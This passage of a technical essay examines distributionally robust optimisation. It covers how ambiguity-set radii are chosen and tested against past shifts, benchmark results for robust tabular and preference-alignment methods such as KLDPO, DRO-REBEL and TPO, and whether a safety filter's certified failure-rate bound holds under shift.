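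Without the variable, an X-shift set, which covers only changes in the inputs, excludes Puerto Rico at every radius, because people with the same recorded answers earn different amounts there than in California. When the variable is added, much more of the difference between the two places comes from how many people give each answer, which reweighting the Californians can reproduce. Adding this one column therefore brought the shift closer to being covered by an X-shift set than any change of divergence could have.

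This comparison calls for caution because Liu, Wang and colleagues had labelled data from Puerto Rico, which a developer would not have before launch. Extra detail can also weaken the guarantee, as when logging full texts raised the filter's KL bound from 1.77% to 3.9%.

### Robust training against ordinary training

Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong report in their 2025 revision that robust methods, which train against an ambiguity set, did no better than ordinary ones, and that their performance varied a great deal between types of shift. They also found that the class of model and the care taken in tuning affected accuracy more than the choice of ambiguity set or its radius.

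*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), an earlier benchmark, found similar results. It compared 19 methods on 15 tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy. The robust methods included Group DRO and training against chi-squared and bounded-ratio sets. No method consistently beat well-tuned ordinary models. Some robust methods reduced the gap between accuracy before and after the shift, but they also lowered accuracy before it, which can narrow the gap without improving predictions for anyone in the new population.

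TableShift's design may partly explain why the choice of set made so little difference. Gardner and colleagues used an ordinary neural network for every robust method, as earlier work had done, while the strongest baselines were tree ensembles such as XGBoost. Comparing the two therefore changes both the model class and the training objective. A cleaner test would keep the model class the same, especially given the 2025 finding that model class matters more than the set.

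The benchmarks also differ on whether accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it. Gardner and colleagues found a strong linear relation between the two, with a correlation of 0.81. If that held generally, a developer could choose the model that tests best. In WhyShift, the relation was weak wherever changed outcomes dominated the shift. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team plotted. Gardner and colleagues combined 15 tasks in one plot, whereas Liu, Wang and colleagues fitted a separate line for each shift in WhyShift. An easy task tends to give high accuracy both before and after its shift, so combining tasks produces a line even if the ranking of models within each task is unstable.

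The size of a drop also depends heavily on which pair of training and test populations researchers choose. In TableShift's income task, which splits census data by region, the baseline lost 1.25 points, compared with 10.3 for the shift from California to Puerto Rico. TableShift's largest drop, 34.5 points, came from predicting students' answers at schools absent from the training data.

TableShift doesn't settle whether X-shifts or Y|X-shifts dominate, because it wasn't mainly designed to separate them. Gardner and colleagues found that the accuracy gap was larger where the shares of the two labels had changed more. Group DRO with the labels as groups should suit exactly that change if the data within each label stay the same. Methods designed for changed label shares did not remove this relationship, which suggests that the data within each label changed too.

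### What a few new labels can do

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the census comparisons to 7,650 shifts from one state to another. They tested 261,000 configurations of 22 algorithms, including five DRO methods with KL, chi-squared, Wasserstein, bounded-ratio and combined sets. The shifts are far from independent, because each of the three datasets uses every ordered pair of the same 51 places.

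Their own method writes each census record as a sentence, uses a language model to convert the sentence into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and trains a small neural network on the embeddings. Among the moves where the best method led the runner-up by more than one percentage point, the embeddings did best in 85% for income and 78% for moving house, but only 45% for public health insurance.

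Training the small network further on 32 labelled people from the new state raised the insurance figure to 56%. The improvement was largest where outcomes had changed most, averaging 5.4 points over the 500 worst moves for insurance and 1.2 points over all 2,550. Even the version without further training used 32 labels from the new state to choose its settings, so this comparison doesn't show how the methods would do without labels.

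That pattern favours recertifying rather than relying on a wide set when outcomes change, at least where labels are easy to get. But 32 labels, though enough to adjust a classifier that is often wrong, are far too few to certify a low failure rate. Certifying a 2% limit for the filter took about 390 labels, even before any shift.

### Accuracy after training does not test a bound

Each comparison in these benchmarks trains a model against an ambiguity set and then measures its accuracy in one new place. That doesn't check whether a certified bound held, so the results aren't evidence that ambiguity sets fail.

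A model's accuracy in a state does not show whether its certified bound is valid there. A robust model may be less accurate in Louisiana than an ordinary one even though its loss there is well below the bound, and another may do well in a state far outside its set. Hu and colleagues' results on classification also predict that training against a joint f-divergence ball will often return the ordinary classifier. So even if a ball around the Californian data contained Puerto Rico's distribution and the certificate held, the training might not have improved the classifier.

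If the published accuracies put the loss in the new place above the bound, that place was outside the set. In the income example, the error rate rose from 18.3% to 28.6% in Puerto Rico. If we treat those rates as exact, every KL ball over inputs and outcomes with a radius below about 0.03 gives a bound under 28.6%, so no such ball contains Puerto Rico. A larger ball may or may not contain it, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

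The tabular evidence counts strongly against assuming fixed outcomes without checking, an assumption that affects which shifts the guarantee covers. It also counts against expecting a better classifier merely from training against an ambiguity set. It is much weaker evidence on whether a joint ball with a large radius would have given a true and useful certificate.

### Ambiguity sets for preferences

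Liu, Wang and colleagues expect Y|X-shifts to be weaker in language and vision, because a text or an image usually contains most of what determines the right label. Preferences are an exception, because two people can read the same prompt and the same two answers and choose differently, and training data rarely include enough about the person to explain why.

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a language model on such choices. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $a^+$ and a rejected response $a^-$. Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to a response, and $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ the probability before this stage of training. DPO calculates a margin $m$ and a loss $\ell$,

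$$m=\gamma\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^-\mid x)}\right],\qquad \ell=\ln(1+e^{-m}),$$

where $\gamma$ is a scale factor. The loss falls as training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts an ambiguity set around the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and choices, and minimises the worst-case DPO loss. In principle, everything in the data may vary. The method has a KL version, KLDPO, and a Wasserstein version, WDPO, and the algorithms that people run in practice allow rather different shifts.

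KLDPO weights each recorded comparison in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where the user chooses the *temperature* $\tau$. This is exponential tilting with $\beta=1/\tau$. If a tenth of the judges in the data like short answers, reweighting can give their comparisons most of the total weight. If a comparison appears only once in the data, reweighting cannot reverse its label, because it changes only how much the comparison counts.

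Readers also can't work out the radius, or which distributions the set contained, from the temperature $\tau$ alone. The KL divergence also depends on the losses, which change throughout training. At $\tau=0.1$, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times its weight. At $\tau=0.005$, which Xu and colleagues use for some models, the formula gives it about 485 million times the weight.

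WDPO leaves the comparisons equally weighted and adds a penalty to the average loss:

$$\rho\,\sqrt{E_{\hat P}\big[\lVert\nabla_z\ell\rVert^2\big]}.$$

The gradient measures how steeply the loss changes when a comparison $z$ changes slightly. Text and choices are discrete, so computing it requires representing them continuously. The penalty protects against small changes in that representation, but a judge reversing a choice is a large change.

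The penalty approximates the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of order 2, but the result that justifies it assumes that the radius $\rho$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, which suits sampling error. The result does not cover a fixed $\rho$ chosen to guard against a real change in preferences.

### Gains over a weak baseline

Xu and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment. In the first, they used an emotion classifier in place of the judges. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on preferences that strongly favoured fear over anger, then moved the test preferences step by step towards anger. As the preferences shifted, DPO's performance fell, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable and outperformed it.

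In the second, preferences came from ArmoRM, a model that scores responses on 19 qualities. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tested it on five scores, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

The third experiment used an established set of public benchmarks. Its results look less impressive beside another team's results for ordinary DPO. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same eight-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, on different preference data. (Their robust method is discussed below.) All scores are percentages.

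| Benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | DPO, Jian and Yang | TPO, radius 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 3 | 22 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29 | 31 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 44 | 36 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 | 37.1 |

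KLDPO's scores are close to those of Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO on every row. The most likely explanation is that Xu and colleagues' DPO run went wrong, perhaps by training too long or too fast, and that KLDPO limited the damage. The two teams used different data and training lengths, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it fits the tabular finding that tuning can matter more than the ambiguity set. The benchmark questions have right answers, so they don't measure how well a model serves people with different preferences.

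### Regression in place of choices

Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, keep the sets and replace the loss. Their method, DRO-REBEL, starts from an algorithm called REBEL, which takes two responses $a^1$ and $a^2$ to a prompt and uses a reward function $r$ to score them. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which an update raises the log-probability of $a^1$ minus the amount by which it raises that of $a^2$. The loss is

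$$\Big(\tfrac1\eta\,\Delta-\big[r(x,a^1)-r(x,a^2)\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The model therefore learns how much better one response is, where DPO learns only which one won. The Wasserstein version adds a gradient penalty, the KL version reweights the examples, and the chi-squared version needs a search for only one extra number. If the reward function stays fixed, reweighting changes which prompts and responses count, but the function still favours the same response in each pair. Covering a change in what people want would then require the rewards themselves to vary.

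The main advance is a faster proven rate at which the error in the robust model's parameters shrinks as the number of comparisons, $n$, grows. Xu and colleagues proved only a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error could take 16 times as many comparisons. Sahu and Wells prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, the same as for ordinary DPO, at which halving the error takes four times as many. Their argument also improves the rate for WDPO and KLDPO. They assume that rewards and the model's log-probabilities depend linearly on its parameters, and that the data vary enough to determine every parameter.

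Both rates describe how quickly a model trained on a sample approaches the robust model for the source distribution. Neither depends on the deployment distribution, and a faster rate doesn't add any shifts to the set.

Sahu and Wells repeated the emotion and ArmoRM tests and added a third. For this one, they applied their models without further training to HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses. They report that DRO-REBEL did better than earlier robust and ordinary methods on all three tests. The third is the most informative because its preferences come from people rather than from an adjusted mixture of scores.

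### A separate limit for groups, prompts and choices

Jian and Yang's method names what may change. TPO, or tri-level preference optimisation, uses three limits:

- The shares of groups in the data may shift by up to a chosen total variation.
- Within each group, prompts may move by a limited Wasserstein distance in the space of their embeddings.
- For each prompt and pair of responses, the probability of the opposite choice may rise from zero to at most $\rho$.

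The pairs of responses offered for each prompt stay fixed. With these limits, unlike in KLDPO, the same pair can receive the opposite choice, and the worst case is simple to calculate. Reversing a choice changes the loss from $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ to $\ln(1+e^{m})$, a difference of exactly $m$. The opponent therefore reverses as many choices as the limit allows whenever $m$ is positive, and the robust loss is

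$$\ln(1+e^{-m})+\rho\,\max(m,0).$$

Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin, but when $\rho$ is below one half, this loss is lowest at a margin of $m=\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. At that margin, the model's implied confidence in the recorded choice is $1-\rho$, so a limit of $\rho=5\%$ stops training from pushing confidence above 95%.

Jian and Yang tested TPO on emotional preferences again, with a shift for each limit. They sorted the data into six clusters and changed the shares from 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% in training to equal shares in the test. They replaced at most one word in each prompt with a synonym, from a list of six words. They changed the preferences from 80% fear and 20% anger to 20% fear and 80% anger. The table shows how often the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ranked the two responses correctly, averaged over three runs.

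| Shift in the test | DPO | Group limit only | Prompt limit only | Choice limit only | All three limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 84.9% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| Groups | 81.8% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Prompts | 83.2% | 83.5% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| Choices | 82.9% | 82.3% | 85.0% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| All at once | 82.6% | 82.1% | 84.4% | 83.2% | 85.3% |

The full method did best in every row, although some of its leads are smaller than the variation between runs. When the limits were used separately, the prompt limit gained about two points over DPO under a shift in choices, while the choice limit gained only 0.4. Under a shift in groups, the three limits did about equally well. These results are surprising because, if a set helped by containing the shift, each limit should have helped most with its own kind of shift.

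The results also depend on the model. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary DPO reached 87.4% with all the shifts at once, more than TPO achieved on Qwen. WDPO beat DPO under every shift on Qwen but had a lower average than DPO under every shift on Llama.

### Shifts built to fit the set

Nearly all of these preference tests use shifts that the researchers constructed, with scoring models in place of people. Jian and Yang's benchmark goes furthest, with a shift for each part of the set. A method does well in such a test partly because the test was designed around the same kinds of change as the method. In the tabular benchmarks, by contrast, most shifts come from real differences between places, and the robust methods showed no general advantage.

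Even the constructed shifts were probably outside the sets. Changing the six clusters to equal shares is a shift of 0.317 in total variation, but the largest group limit that Jian and Yang tried was 0.2. The choice limit, which applies to each pair separately and was never above 20%, was also too small. They label the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, so if the new mixture of emotions changes the order of a pair, the label reverses completely, and one such reversal puts the test distribution outside the set.

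Jian and Yang chose the limits by accuracy on unshifted data, which explains why the limits are unrelated to the size of the test shifts. The gains in accuracy are still real, but they are evidence that the penalties act as useful regularisation (they keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), rather than evidence that a worst-case bound held.

A test closer to deployment would train on one population's choices, then ask a second population about the same pairs to measure how many choices change and by how much. If most of the second population prefers the response that the first rejected, the set includes that reversal only when $\rho$ exceeds one half. The robust loss is then lowest at a margin of zero, so training against the set teaches the model nothing about which response to prefer, for any comparison in that group.

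## How to set the radius and test the set against deployment data

Jian and Yang chose their limits on unshifted data, so the limits were too small for their own test shifts. Most standard rules for setting a radius have the same weakness because they measure only how far a sample is likely to lie from the distribution it came from.

For an f-divergence over a fixed list of $m$ categories, Rahimian and Mehrotra give the usual rule for 95% confidence:

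$$\delta=\frac{f''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95},$$

where $n$ is the sample size and the last factor is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. With three kinds of request and 10,000 tests, the KL radius is 0.0003. That ball contains the true mix of requests at the time of the test with about 95% probability, and it bounds the failure rate at 0.65%. Change A is at a divergence of 0.041, more than a hundred times as far. The rule is approximate, but a stricter one doesn't help much. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) cites a bound that holds at every sample size for KL divergence with its arguments reversed. It gives a radius of 0.003, while Change A is at 0.025 on that measure.

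The usual rule gives a larger radius for a smaller test, which makes the smaller test appear better. With only 73 requests, the radius would be 0.041, enough to cover Change A, although the company would know far less about its filter.

A company that wants to cover both sampling error and distribution shift needs a separate allowance for each. Only the allowance for sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. Wasserstein distance and total variation obey the triangle inequality, so the company can add the two allowances to get the radius. KL divergence doesn't obey it, so with KL it is safer to centre the set on the source distribution, give it the shift radius, and add the sampling error to the bound.

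### Why more data barely shrink a high-dimensional ball

Sampling error is a harder problem for Wasserstein sets. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) proves that an order-1 ball around a large enough sample contains the source distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$ if its radius is

$$\varepsilon_n(\beta)=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)},$$

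where $d\neq2$ is the number of dimensions and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how quickly large values become rare. In high dimensions the radius therefore shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$.

| Dimensions | $n^{-1/d}$ with 10,000 samples | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1,024 times as much |
| 100 | 0.91 | about $10^{30}$ times as much |

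For comparison, $n^{-1/2}$ with 10,000 samples is 0.01.

The sample puts all its probability on $n$ points, so turning it into the source distribution means spreading that probability into the space between them. A grid with ten points along each side has 100 points in a square but $10^{100}$ in a 100-dimensional cube. Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so testing more requests would hardly reduce the guaranteed radius.

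Rahimian and Mehrotra warn that even when someone can calculate the constants, the resulting set may be too conservative to be practical. The 2015 paper itself recommends setting the radius by resampling the data or by cross-validation.

In cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into several parts, trains at each candidate radius on all but one part, and measures the loss on the part left out. If the split is random, every part comes from the same distribution, so the chosen radius again reflects sampling error. Leaving out whole months or regions would at least include some real shifts in the comparison.

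### Valid bounds from smaller balls

A ball's worst-case loss can exceed the source's expected loss even if the ball doesn't contain the source distribution. Researchers have used this to avoid the dimension problem. In a linear model, for example, the loss depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, so most differences between a sample and its source don't affect the loss, and a radius that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ is enough.

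*Profile methods* apply the same idea to fitting a model. Blanchet and colleagues describe choosing the smallest radius for which, with 95% probability, the ball contains at least one distribution whose best model is also the best model for the source. The source itself may lie outside the ball. This radius also avoids the $n^{-1/d}$ rate.

These results make DRO much less conservative about sampling error, but they give no information about shift. The best model for the source and the expected loss under the source both depend only on the distribution that produced the test data. Two companies with identical test data would get the same radius even if one served a stable group of customers and the other faced a new attack every week.

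Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, show how much of a radius is left for shift. They use a Wasserstein ball of order 2 with radius $\rho$ around the sample. Let $P$ be the source distribution and let $\rho_n$, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, be the part that sampling error uses up. With high probability, the worst-case loss over the ball is at least the expected loss under every $Q$ that satisfies

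$$W_2^2(P,Q)\le\rho\,(\rho-\rho_n).$$

If $\rho_n=0.01$, a radius of 0.01 allows no shift, and a radius of 0.05 allows shifts of up to $\sqrt{0.05\times0.04}\approx0.045$. The result requires smooth losses on a bounded range of data, so it doesn't apply directly to a failure rate. The radius must also stay well below a critical value. Beyond that value, the set includes a distribution with all the data where the loss is highest, so the bound becomes the maximum loss.

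### Testing a set on past shifts

A test sample can't show how far the next deployment distribution will move. The most direct evidence is a record of how far earlier ones moved, which a company could use as follows:

1. Collect pairs of datasets from earlier launches, months or regions. Each pair consists of the data available at testing and labelled data from the deployment that followed.
2. Measure the distance between the two datasets in each pair, using every metric under consideration.
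3. Estimate how much of each distance is sampling noise, for example by measuring the distance between random halves of one dataset.
4. Set the radius on some of the pairs, then count how many of the others fall inside the set.
5. For those other pairs, compare the actual loss with the bound that the company would have certified.
6. Construct shifts that are missing from the record, and check whether the set contains them and whether the bound holds.

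Each pair should have about the same time between testing and deployment as the new certificate will have. A filter's traffic may drift a little each month, so distances measured after one month would understate the shift after a year.

The measurements need to include whatever the set holds fixed. Suppose the company uses the KL ball over kinds of request, with each kind's failure rate fixed, and measures only the mix of requests. Change C doesn't change the mix, so its measured distance is zero. The failure rate after Change C, 0.87%, is also below the bound of any ball large enough to cover Change A. The shift would therefore pass both checks even though the set doesn't contain it. The company would notice only by comparing failure rates within each kind, which requires labeled deployment data.

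Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, and this noise can hide a real shift. Two samples of 500 requests from the filter's test mix typically differ by a KL divergence of about 0.003, which is small compared with Change A. If the company compares full texts, almost every request is unique, so the KL divergence between any two samples is infinite. Wasserstein distances between embeddings are finite, but in 100 dimensions the noise can easily hide a shift that affects 4% of traffic. The company may therefore have to measure shifts in coarser variables, such as kinds of request or a few scores, and its evidence of coverage will then apply only to those variables.

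Calculating the distances also introduces error. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, August 2026), which is separate from the work on stock returns described earlier, uses a fast approximation for data with several dimensions. In 12 cases where Guo also computed exact distances between samples, the approximation converged in 10, with an average error of 25%. One remedy is to replace each distance with an upper limit. Guo proves that if the limit for the next shift is at least the true distance with 98% probability, a radius set to cover such limits with 95% probability still covers the next shift with at least 93% probability.

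### A bound can hold when the set misses

The fourth and fifth steps can give very different results. In one of Guo's tests, on 4,000 simulated portfolio problems, a radius set by resampling averaged 0.029. By Guo's approximate measure, the ball never contained the true distribution, yet the certified bound held in all 4,000 cases.

A radius tuned only to keep the certified bound valid, like the one Zhou and colleagues used, can be much smaller than one large enough for the set to contain the deployment distribution. Tuning it this way is reasonable if the only goal is a valid bound for one system, but the resulting radius depends on that system's loss. If the company retrained its filter, it would have to repeat the check, because a shift that was harmless to the old filter could cause many failures in the new one. A radius based on distances would still apply, provided the retraining didn't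 change what users send.

Constructed shifts are useful because a record may contain nothing like the next problem. For the filter, testers could raise the share of disguised requests, add a new kind, or reword the disguised ones, as in Changes A, B and C. They could then publish which of these changes lie inside the set. This checks where the set's boundary is, but not how often real shifts cross it.

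### Why 95% coverage takes 19 past shifts

Counting past shifts leads to a simple guarantee if past and future shifts are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. Suppose there are $T$ past shifts with distances $R_1,\dots,R_T$, and the next one has distance $R_{T+1}$. Each of the $T+1$ shifts is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most $1/(T+1)$. If the company sets the radius to the largest past distance, then

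$$\Pr(R_{T+1}\le\delta)\ge\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

This reaches 95% when $T=19$. With fewer past shifts, this argument alone gives no 95% guarantee at any finite radius. A 90% guarantee takes 9 past shifts and a 99% guarantee takes 99. With a longer record, the company can use a distance below the largest. In general, the radius is the distance with rank $\lceil(T+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, where $\beta$ is the accepted chance of a miss. With 39 past shifts and a 95% target, that is the second largest distance.

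The sample size for setting the radius is the number of shifts, so a million requests from one month count as only one observation. Guo's study of real financial returns, which tested portfolios from 2007 to 2025, had too few shifts for the 95% rule. The rule required the 13th smallest distance, but each calibration used 12 earlier periods and so had only 12 distances. The radius was therefore infinite, and Guo reports the affected methods as inactive.

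Suppose the company has 19 comparable monthly records for its filter, and the largest KL divergence over kinds of request was 0.03. A ball of that radius bounds the failure rate at 1.55%. If the months are exchangeable, the next month's mix has at least a 95% chance of lying inside the ball. Change A would fall outside the ball and push the failure rate to 1.77%, above the bound.

The 95% is also only an average over all the records the company might have had, and some records contain only small shifts by chance. If the shifts are independent draws from one distribution, the largest of 19 has a 14% chance ($0.9^{19}$) of covering less than 90% of future shifts. To be 95% confident that the radius covers at least 95% of future shifts, the company needs 59 past shifts, since $0.95^{59}<0.05$.

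The guarantee also covers only the next shift. If a certificate has to last through the next 12 monthly shifts, the chance that none of them exceeds the largest of $T$ past shifts is $T/(T+12)$. With 19 past shifts, that chance is only 61%. Reaching 95% takes 228 past shifts, or 19 years of monthly records.

All of this assumes that the company chose its metric without looking at the calibration pairs. If it tries ten metrics and keeps the one whose largest past distance gives the most attractive bound, the argument fails. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* makes the same point about decisions that an optimizer picks from the data. The company could choose the metric on one group of pairs, set the radius on a second and test the resulting set on a third, but then it needs even more pairs. If all 20 pairs in a third group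 fall inside the set, that rules out a miss rate above 14% with 95% confidence, but it does not confirm a miss rate as low as 5%.

### Radii without a long record

Few companies have 19 comparable shifts for a new system, so one substitute is expert judgement. Sun and colleagues convert experts' estimates of how stable each feature is into moving costs, and they set the radius to $-\ln\theta$, where $\theta$ comes from a statistical test of how unlikely a shift may be. Suppose again that a survey question has three possible answers and that experts expect 90% of answers to stay the same, so changing one has a moving cost of 2.9. If only that question can change, a radius of 0.29 allows up to 10% of answers to change, which corresponds to $\theta=0.75$. Setting $\theta=0.5$ would allow up to 24% to change. Experts can debate these percentages, but someone still has to choose $\theta$.

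Rahimian and Mehrotra describe another method for cases where the future may differ from the past. It compares the loss from trusting the nominal distribution too much with the loss from preparing for every possible distribution, and picks the smallest radius that balances the two. This sets a level of caution but doesn't estimate the probability that the ambiguity set contains the next shift.

### Learned centres and radii under shift

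Guo's August 2026 study tested what happens to calibrated sets when the calibration data stop being representative. The method first predicts how far the centre of the set will be from the true distribution, using features such as sample size and volatility. It then compares these predictions with the distances in separate calibration cases and adds a margin using the ranking rule above.

The shift experiment compared three versions of the ambiguity set, with a target of containing the true distribution 95% of the time, on 1,000 test cases in each of four conditions. The first version used a *conditional* model, a neural network that predicts a different distribution for each context. The second centred the set on the observed sample and ignored the context. The third added a safety margin to the conditional model's radius. The table shows how often each set contained the true distribution,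 by Guo's approximate measure.

| Condition | Sample as centre | Conditional model | Conditional model with safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar contexts | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Contexts below the training range | 95.5% | 91.0% | 97.6% |
| Contexts above the training range | 95.5% | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Model's assumptions deliberately wrong | 68.9% | 19.4% | 33.2% |
| **All conditions** | **88.8%** | **70.3%** | **81.4%** |

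In familiar contexts, both calibrated versions came close to their target, as the theory predicts. In unfamiliar contexts the conditional model did worse, presumably because it relied on a relation between context and outcome learned from familiar cases. When that relation was wrong, the set was centred in the wrong place and its radius was too small to make up for it. The simpler centre also led to slightly better decisions on average. This is good evidence against judging a learned set by its small radius, although it comes from one simulated problem and one type of network.

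An overall rate near the target can also hide failures. In another test, on 25,000 simulated stock-ordering problems, the calibrated sets contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, but the rate ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand pattern and sample size. The calibration also didn't improve the orders, because in this problem the radius adds the same penalty to every order quantity, so changing it changes the bound without affecting the decision.

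Guo then simulated a single sequence of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change and a gradual one. An adaptive method adjusted the radius as new results arrived, widening it after the abrupt change and narrowing it once conditions settled. It covered 94.9% of steps and took 123 observations to recover from the abrupt change. A method that gave recent data more weight covered 94.7% but took 292 observations to recover. The radius calibrated only at the start covered 59.3% and never recovered.

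This favours updating the radius wherever the company can keep measuring shifts after launch. But an adaptive radius doesn't give the company a fixed certificate at launch, because the bound changes whenever the radius does. The 94.9% is also an average over the whole sequence, so many of the misses could cluster just after a change, when attackers would be using a new disguise to get past the filter.

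### Shifts that respond to the system

Exchangeability is hard to defend when the system changes the data. A stricter filter may lead some users to reword harmless requests and others to leave, and neither reaction appears in records from before the filter existed.

*Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) studies this problem for a seller who sets prices and observes customers' demand. One part of its radius covers sampling error, and the other is proportional to the largest distance from any available decision to the nearest one the seller has tried. Trying new prices reduces the second part, but collecting more sales records at familiar prices doesn't. Similarly, if the company had run its filter only at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, it would need an extra allowance before launching at 0.9. Setting that allowance requires an estimate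 of how strongly users respond to the threshold. A limited trial at 0.8 would reduce the distance to the nearest tested threshold from 0.3 to 0.1.

Adversaries make the problem worse because they can choose the shift after seeing the system. Blanchet and colleagues list deliberate manipulation by malicious actors among the causes of distribution shift. Attackers who know that the company's KL radius is 0.03 can push the distribution outside the set by replacing enough ordinary requests with disguised ones to raise the disguised share above about 4.3%. The 19 earlier months that stayed inside the set are weak evidence about whether attackers will do this, because people then were responding to an older filter and perhaps had no reason to attack it.

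Constructed shifts matter more here than the historical record. The company could pay testers to search for the most damaging change they can produce with a realistic amount of time and money, then check whether the set contains it. This still doesn't give the probability that the set covers a real attack, because real attackers may be more skilled or more numerous than the testers.

The company can sometimes enforce a radius. Suppose it limits how many requests new accounts can send, so that attackers supply at most 1% of traffic, and suppose everyone else's requests stay as they were in testing. The deployment distribution is then within 1% of the test distribution in total variation, whatever the attackers send. Even if the filter fails on all their requests, the overall failure rate is at most $0.99\times0.57\%+1\%$, or about 1.56%. Setting the radius this way requires no data on past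 shifts, and it covers Change B if the new requests come from new accounts. It wouldn't cover Change A, because people with established accounts can also follow instructions they find online.

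## Who should choose the set

Setting a radius takes both evidence about past shifts and a decision about how much risk to accept. With 19 monthly records, a company that accepts a 5% chance of a miss must use the largest past distance, while one that accepts a 10% chance can use the second largest. If those distances are 0.03 and 0.02, the bound on the filter's failure rate is 1.55% for the first company and 1.34% for the second. Both have the same records, so studying the records more closely wouldn't settle which company is right.

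### Information or attitude

Economists have argued over a similar question in the theory of individual choice. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler described a person who has a set $C$ of probability distributions instead of a single one. The person works out the worst expected utility of each option $f$ over the set, then picks the option for which this worst figure is highest:

$$\max_f\ \min_{P\in C} E_P[u(f)].$$

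The rule is called *maxmin expected utility*. If utility is the negative of loss, it means choosing the system with the lowest worst-case expected loss over an ambiguity set.

Gilboa and Schmeidler started with conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets those conditions chooses as if using such a set. The most distinctive condition is *uncertainty aversion*: if two bets are equally attractive, a mixture of them is at least as attractive as either. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, the preferences determine $C$ uniquely.

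A person's preferences between bets do not determine why the person has a particular ambiguity set. Suppose one urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. For someone who allows for every possible mixture, the worst-case chance of drawing black from the second urn is zero. For someone whose set runs from 40% to 60% black, it is 40%. Both prefer to bet on black from the first urn, where the chance is 50%. The second person may know something about the second urn, or may know nothing about it and be less cautious.

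Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, point out that the 1989 theory cannot separate these explanations, because it does not include the person's information. Their own model has two sets. The first, $\mathcal I$, contains every distribution that the information allows. The second is a selection from $\mathcal I$, and the person takes the worst case over this selection. In the most specific version, the person shrinks $\mathcal I$ towards a central distribution $s$ by an amount that depends on a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Written for losses, the resulting figure is

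$$(1-\varepsilon)\,E_s[\ell]+\varepsilon\max_{Q\in\mathcal I}E_Q[\ell].$$

At $\varepsilon=1$ the person prepares for everything the information allows, and at $\varepsilon=0$ only for the central distribution.

Suppose the company knows only that disguised requests will replace ordinary ones and make up between 1% and 5% of traffic. At the midpoint of 3%, the filter fails on 1.17% of requests. The worst-case failure rate is 1.77% at $\varepsilon=1$, where the set covers the full range, and 1.47% at $\varepsilon=0.5$, where it covers 2% to 4%.

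Either figure could be a reasonable basis for a private decision. But other people rely on a certificate, and the 1.47% bound leaves out traffic consistent with the company's own information. This suggests that a certificate should cover everything consistent with the evidence, with any tolerance for risk stated separately as an accepted chance of a miss. That is an inference from the model, which Gajdos and colleagues built for individual choices, not for guarantees to others.

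Nehring (2016) argues that formal inference from people's choices cannot establish anything beyond their behaviour. Similarly, readers cannot tell from a published radius alone whether it is small because past shifts were small or because the company was willing to take a chance. If the radius is based on information about shifts, the company owes its readers evidence. If it reflects an attitude to risk, someone needs the authority to accept that risk for the people whom failures would harm.

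### Competing claims to the choice

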